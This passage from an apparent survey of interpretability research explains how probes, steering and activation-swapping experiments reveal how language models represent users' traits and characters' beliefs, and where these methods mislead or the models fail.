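The classifier did about as well as the probes, even when given only the user's messages. The invented users revealed who they were in those messages, as their instructions required. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations.

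The share recovered is meaningless here because there is so little headroom. In the reading probes, it ranges from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender. The scores neither establish nor rule out that Llama 2 Chat has a model of its user, because a network that had inferred the user's age would get the same score as one that merely passed the words along. The steering results are separate evidence that the chatbot's replies can depend on these directions, but they don't show how well it places real users along them.

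Garg also examined a case in which wording explains almost none of the probes' success. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to tell whether a statement is true. Probes trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 0.97 when tested on translations from Spanish to English. A classifier trained only on the wording of the number statements scored 0.49 on the translations, which is no better than chance. The probes therefore closed 94 per cent of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score of 1. Testing only on more number comparisons would have shown little, because wording alone is enough to score 0.97 to 0.99 on those. Probes for characters' beliefs could be tested in a similar way, by training them on stories about moved objects and testing them on conversations that people leave and rejoin.

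A low probe score can also mislead, because the network may hold the information in different terms. Researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, and probed it for the colour on each square. Garg's linear probe scored 0.74, below the 0.80 reached by assuming that every disc keeps its original colour. A linear probe scored 0.99 when the labels were instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Similarly, a network might represent that Sally is wrong about the marble without representing, in a form a linear probe can read, that she thinks it is in the basket.

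### Reading a falling score

Garg tested whether a drop in a probe's accuracy in a new situation means that the network's internal representation has got worse. The test used small networks that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The best way to weight the studies depends partly on how precise each one is and partly on how much the true effect varies between them. The network receives the precision as input but has to infer the variation. Garg probed the largest network for the total weight, then changed the data so that random error in the individual studies mattered more.

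| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (stated precision only) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling (all the data) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the noisier data contained less information about the variation between studies. The network still recovered about the same share of what could be known, but its predictions got worse. Its error rose from 3 per cent above that of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variation to about twice that estimator's error.

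A probe for a user's mood might do worse on short messages than on long ones only because short messages reveal less. Bortoletto and colleagues' random tokens removed nothing from the story, so the highest achievable accuracy can't have fallen, and the drop in accuracy points to the network. A rise in accuracy can also reflect a change in the available information. Probes of cooking agents became more accurate over an episode, but the agents had also seen more of their partners by then.

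The ceiling is usually unknown outside such artificial tasks. Garg sets it to 1 for most of the published language-model probes, which understates the share of information recovered. Using a weak classifier to set the floor overstates that share. The floor and ceiling also can't show whether a network uses the information.

### What the sender of a message wants

If the wording can give an attribute away, researchers can write stimuli that make this difficult. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) does this with pairs of messages from people sharing something they made. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse now works, but earlier in the message one sender mentions being proud of it and the other asks for blunt criticism. The probe reads the activations just before the model replies, so it can't get the answer from the last few words.

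Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each request, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. The increase suggests that the network computed the information the probe detects rather than copying it from the input. But that information doesn't have to be a view of the sender, because "Be blunt" and "I'd rather hear the flaws" mean nearly the same thing, and any network that processes English well should represent them similarly.

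In a harder version, the sender doesn't state the preference. They say that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want it appreciated, or that it is going in a portfolio, which suggests they want it checked. Probes of six models identified the intended preference 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for word counts. This is better evidence that the models infer what people want. But Kwon decided which answers were right, and real senders might disagree. For example, someone giving their mother a birdhouse may want to know if its roof is loose.

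The models didn't always act on the stated preference. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B refrained from offering feedback only 65 per cent of the time, even though the probe identified the preference every time. Two of the other five models did about as badly, while the other three refrained 82 to 93 per cent of the time. Models can similarly predict an opponent's move but fail to choose the right reply, though here the prediction comes from a probe rather than the model's own answer.

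Steering raised Qwen2.5-3B's figure from 65 to 98 per cent, but Kwon had to search for a direction that worked. The difference between average activations failed at layer 24, even though the probe was perfect there, while the probe's own weights worked at layer 30. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the opposite choice of direction, but Kwon also changed the layer, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. The successful direction had little in common with the one for offering feedback in general, which is evidence against the idea that steering just suppressed feedback. At full strength, however, steering could also override an explicit request for criticism.

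### Using the model's own answers as labels

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to read what a model believes about its user, whether or not the belief is true. They gave three open models real conversations and adversarial prompts, then asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, education and trust in AI. They treated the probabilities the model gave to the options, averaged over different orderings, as its beliefs.

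The method then uses two copies of the model. The first reads the conversation, and a trained projection compresses its activations into 128 numbers. The second receives only a question about the user, and another projection adds those 128 numbers to its activations. Training adjusts the two projections until the second copy answers as the model did after reading the conversation. Since the second copy never receives the conversation, all its information about the user has to come through the 128 numbers.

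These numbers were almost as easy to read with probes as the full activations, and much better for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing them flipped the model's answer about an attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for steering on the full activations and 13 per cent for random changes. Changing them also flipped answers about the other attributes 37 per cent of the time, so the steering was only partly specific to the intended attribute.

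Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on messages that open with an explicit cue about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations, where the researchers' own method scored about 0.7. The comparison favours their method because they trained it on natural conversations and on the same kind of multiple-choice answers that served as the correct labels. Still, the drop from 0.99 to 0.43 shows that a high score on messages with explicit cues is weak evidence that a probe will work in ordinary use.

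A model's multiple-choice answers may also not reflect what shapes its normal replies. Mixtral's predictions of its opponent in rock-paper-scissors, for example, changed greatly depending on how researchers asked for them. Steering offers a partial check. When Holmov and colleagues changed the 128 numbers, the models' stories and film recommendations changed too. Steering the user's apparent intent also affected whether a model refused the same harmful request. But steering one attribute tends to disturb others, so the change in apparent intent may not be the only cause.

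## How do language models compute what someone else believes?

An interchange intervention can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and see whether the output changes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a simple example. A model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". In a second run, the colour is red. The researchers copy one small part of the activations from the second run into the first, just before the model answers. The model now answers "red", although its text still says "blue". Since nothing else changed, the copied activations must have caused the new answer.

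Searching the whole network takes a long time because each component needs its own run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects first, then test the most promising components exactly. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that such an experiment shows a causal contribution in one particular set-up, not the model's whole algorithm. To get closer to the algorithm, researchers can write down a hypothetical procedure, predict the answer each swap should produce if the model follows it, and check those predictions.

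### Two characters and two drinks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs in very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The right answer is "beer" if the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" if it is what he believes the cup contains. The prompt also includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they did themselves or could observe.

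According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels things by their order in the story, so Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. These labels are patterns in the activations. The model then uses them in an operation the researchers call a lookback, which works much like a cloakroom ticket torn in two. One half, the address, is pinned to your coat, which is the payload. You keep the other half, the pointer, and the attendant matches the two to find your coat. In the model, the attention heads do the matching. This is a sensible way to handle a story whose question comes at the end, because the model processes the details before the question determines which one it needs.

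The model answers the question about Bob's bottle with two lookbacks:

- **Binding lookback.** While reading the story, the model copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer". There they form the address, and the label "first drink" is the payload. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies the same two labels to the end of the prompt as a pointer. The pointer matches the address, and the model retrieves "first drink".
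- **Answer lookback.** The label "first drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at the word "beer", and this time the payload is the word.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, neither drink has the labels for both, which would explain why the model answers "unknown".

### Getting an answer that fits neither story

In one test, the right answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink. A second story mentions the characters and objects in the opposite order and has new drinks, so its right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the very end of the prompt from the second story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, since it had already retrieved the word by then. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong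 for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The activations copied at those layers therefore apparently represented "the first drink" rather than the word "tea".

Similar swaps at other points in the prompt showed where each step takes place:

| What the activations contain | Where in the prompt | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The labels for character and object | their names in the story | 20–34 |
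| Those labels, together with the label for the drink | the drink in the story | 33–38 |
| The label for the right drink | the end of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The right drink itself | the end of the prompt | after 56 |

When Prakash and colleagues swapped the labels at the characters' and objects' names, the model's answer didn't change, as expected, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When they repeated the swap while holding the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

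Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the tests show how the model reaches right answers, not how often. The model was right about 95 per cent of the time on stories like Bob and Carla's, but most of the 15 models the researchers tried were much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller related model, was right 35 per cent of the time. The characters in these stories either know what is in a container or don't, and are never mistaken about it, so the tests are about ignorance rather than false belief.

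### Who can see whom

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob then knows that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback for these stories. It forms a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and when it processes the question, it uses a copy of that label to retrieve information about Carla.

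To test this, they took activations from a story in which one character could see the other and copied them into a story in which he couldn't. Copying the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer only between layers 10 and 23, and copying those at the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both sets. We would expect this if the model has to match information at the visibility sentence with information at the question and answer. The model probably then retrieves the label of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters couldn't confirm this.

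The same steps appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, the only other models that were right more than 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of story. Prakash and colleagues also ran some of the tests on BigToM, a benchmark of more natural stories in which some characters do have false beliefs. The steps occurred in similar layers of Llama-3-70B, but the model stored the labels along different directions in its activations. A tool built to read or change beliefs in one set of stories might therefore fail on another, even if the model follows the same procedure in both. The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary because the benchmark's stories don't allow all the swaps.

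### A slot and a router

Bob's beliefs have to be inferred from what he did and saw, but a text often states what someone believes, and it may state the truth as well. Steele and colleagues studied both cases in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. In a stated-belief story, the reader is told that Anna believes the cup is blue. In an inferred-belief story, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue.

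The researchers searched for eight dimensions of the activations that best changed the model's answer about a stated belief when swapped between runs. They then swapped the same dimensions in stories where the belief had to be inferred. They also did the reverse, searching with inferred beliefs and testing on stated ones. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 is the effect of swapping random dimensions and 1 is the full effect on the kind of story used in the search. Transfer was 0.74 to 0.97 in base models, so these models seem to store both kinds of belief in much the same place, which the researchers call a value slot. The overlap was smaller in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions. Its transfer was only 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs, though it was 0.89 in the other direction.

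Inferred and stated beliefs reach the slot by different routes. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in about 99 per cent of inferred-belief stories. When they added a sentence about who saw what to stated-belief stories, the answer stayed the same in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Steele and colleagues think that inferred beliefs enter the slot through a lookback like the one Prakash's team described, and that stated beliefs enter it directly. They haven't located the part of the network that computes inferred beliefs.

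The slot does not distinguish belief from reality. In another set of stories, Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. The dimensions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 89 to 95 per cent of their usual effect (85 per cent for the reverse transfer in OLMo-2). A probe trained on the activations at the colour words perfectly classified colours as part of Anna's belief or of reality, but the part of the activations that controls the answer does not depend on this information. Someone who relied on the probe might have wrongly concluded that the model distinguishes the two at this point.

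The choice between belief and reality happens at the question instead, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. Suppose a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The model normally completes "The cup is" with "red". The researchers take another story, in which someone believes a hat is green, and copy a few dimensions of the model's activations from the end of that story into the end of the question about the cup. The model then answers "blue", which is Anna's belief. The switch worked every time, in both directions and in all three model families, and the models never answered "green", the colour from the other story. Belief and reality have separate routers. Using the wrong router produced at most 28 per cent of the effect, just under the 30 per cent limit that the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo.

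The same team's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends this account to what is true in a picture, at another time or in a hypothetical situation. If this is right, the models may use a general mechanism to track which version of the world a sentence describes, with no separate machinery for other minds. Similarly, three-year-olds who fail the false-belief task also fail the task about an outdated photograph.

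### Ruling out copying and recency

Models can pass badly designed belief tests by copying a word from the story or by repeating the last one mentioned. Steele and colleagues guarded against copying by naming two colours in every story except the simplest stated-belief ones. When asked what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on stories with one colour and 28 per cent on stories with two. To catch models that repeat the last colour, the researchers randomised the order of events and compared scores between orders. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87 per cent of the time about what Carol thinks, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last.

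By this standard, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed and three with 7 billion passed. Steele and colleagues conclude that the ability to infer beliefs from what characters see emerges between those sizes. But the threshold partly depends on the prompt. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model also reached 87 per cent, this time regardless of order.

A search for dimensions that have the desired effect when swapped may find some that have nothing to do with how the model normally operates. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed the router's dimensions during ordinary runs, without copying in anything from elsewhere. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief dropped from 96 per cent to zero, and correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing random dimensions made almost no difference. A similar test on Qwen2.5-7B had the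 same result, so both models seem to rely on the router. The researchers report no such test for the slot. Prakash and colleagues' main results are less exposed to this problem because they also hold when all the activations at a word are swapped, which requires no search.

### Damaging a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for theory of mind. They estimated how much each parameter affected a model's performance on false-belief stories and matched controls, and excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters could lower its scores. Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 62 to 49 per cent, whereas random changes had no such effect.

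Some individual results differ oddly from these averages. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B improved from 88 to 96 per cent on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers, but fell from 41 to 17 per cent when the container was open. The damage seems to have made the model more likely to predict that characters are mistaken. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported only the most damaging of about 25 settings, which probably exaggerates the typical effect.

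The sensitive parameters affect rotary position encoding, a common method of representing how far apart words are. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this method, was not harmed. The connection is plausible, since a model can't label Bob as the first character without keeping track of order. But the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on a general-knowledge exam, so the parameters are not specific to theory of mind. The experiment supports only the claim that reasoning about beliefs depends on abilities that many other tasks also need. That is weaker than co-author Denghui Zhang's claim, in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release, that models use patterns of this kind to form internal "beliefs".

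### How the ability develops in training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested copies of the Olmo2 and Pythia models, saved at different stages of training, on the stories that Trott and colleagues had used. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out.

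Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose clearly above chance, and they did so late in training, after trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). The smallest Olmo2 model was trained on about as much text but didn't improve. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on only about 300 billion tokens, also stayed at chance. Beating chance apparently requires both a large enough model and a great deal of training text.

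The 13-billion-parameter model learned where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it got better at predicting David's beliefs. We would expect that order if it worked out beliefs from the facts, but other results don't fit. Late in training, the model got better at predicting where David would go when he had missed the move, but worse at completing "David thinks" when he had watched it, so some of the improvement may have been a growing tendency to answer with the original location. It also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although she had moved the wine herself, and GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake about Mark, who had moved the cat. When the researchers asked the 13-billion-parameter model who had put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta.

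A model that reliably tied each character to an object and a place should not make these mistakes. An instruction-trained Olmo2 model of the same size also answered correctly on only 52 per cent of Prakash and colleagues' stories, and on 36 per cent of those that specify who can see whom. The models whose training is open to study may therefore not have fully learned the procedure found in Llama-3-70B.

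Handling stated beliefs seems to require less than inferring them. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models, reports "belief heads" in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. These are attention heads that help the model distinguish what someone is said to believe from what is true, and they form during training as that ability develops. Pythia models still can't reliably infer what someone believes from what that person saw, which fits Steele and colleagues' finding that models process stated and inferred beliefs through different pathways.

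### When the lookup goes wrong

A model can follow a systematic procedure in short stories built from templates and still be unreliable elsewhere. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models they tested could consistently solve the stories that say who can see whom. Neither their stories nor those of Steele and colleagues require the model to predict what anyone will do. GPT-4o often failed at that step even when it had correctly worked out what Mary knew.

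In Bob and Carla's restaurant, nothing is ever taken out of a container, whereas the Sally-Anne test depends on someone moving the marble. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied such changes without any characters' beliefs. Their models read which objects were in each of seven boxes, then instructions to add, move or remove some of them. Using probes at the end of the prompt, the researchers could identify the contents of the box in the question fairly accurately, but not the contents of the others. The models seem to gather the relevant facts all at once when they reach the question, rather than keep track of every box as they read.

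The models use something like a lookback for added objects, but a cruder method for removed ones. This method tags the object so that its name is suppressed everywhere, instead of only for the box it was taken from. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of error, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. The same weakness could affect stories about belief, because a character who missed the removal should still expect the object to be in the box.

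Beliefs about beliefs cause a different kind of failure. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question like "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" can be easy. If all four watched together as someone moved the cake, one event gives the answer. GPT-4 had beaten adults at sixth-order questions on an earlier test, but by the researchers' count, no item in that test required more than three separate events. They wrote new stories in which each layer of belief depends on a different event. Without step-by-step reasoning, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, correctly answered an average of 73.5 per cent of first-order questions and 20 per cent of fourth-order ones. People who couldn't reread the stories got only 7 per cent of the fourth-order questions right. With reasoning switched on, the models reached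 60.5 per cent.

You's team also examined wrong answers, which Prakash and colleagues did not, using two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Many of these answers would have been right for a simpler question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. This was true of 75 per cent of Gemma's errors on fourth-order questions and half of Qwen's. The researchers then hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the model. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event made its answer more than 100,000 times less probable. When it had answered the simpler question instead, hiding that paragraph had little effect, and in 81 to 90 per cent of cases hiding the paragraph that answers the simpler question had the largest effect. In these cases the models evidently retrieved the wrong belief from the story, rather than failing to retrieve one.

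In a further experiment by You and colleagues, the models only recorded who saw or heard what, and an ordinary program used those records to look up the answers. Without extended reasoning, the four recent models averaged 70 per cent on the fourth-order questions, compared with 48 per cent for the best prompting method. When the program received correct records for a sample of 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, so the remaining errors on that sample came from the models' records.
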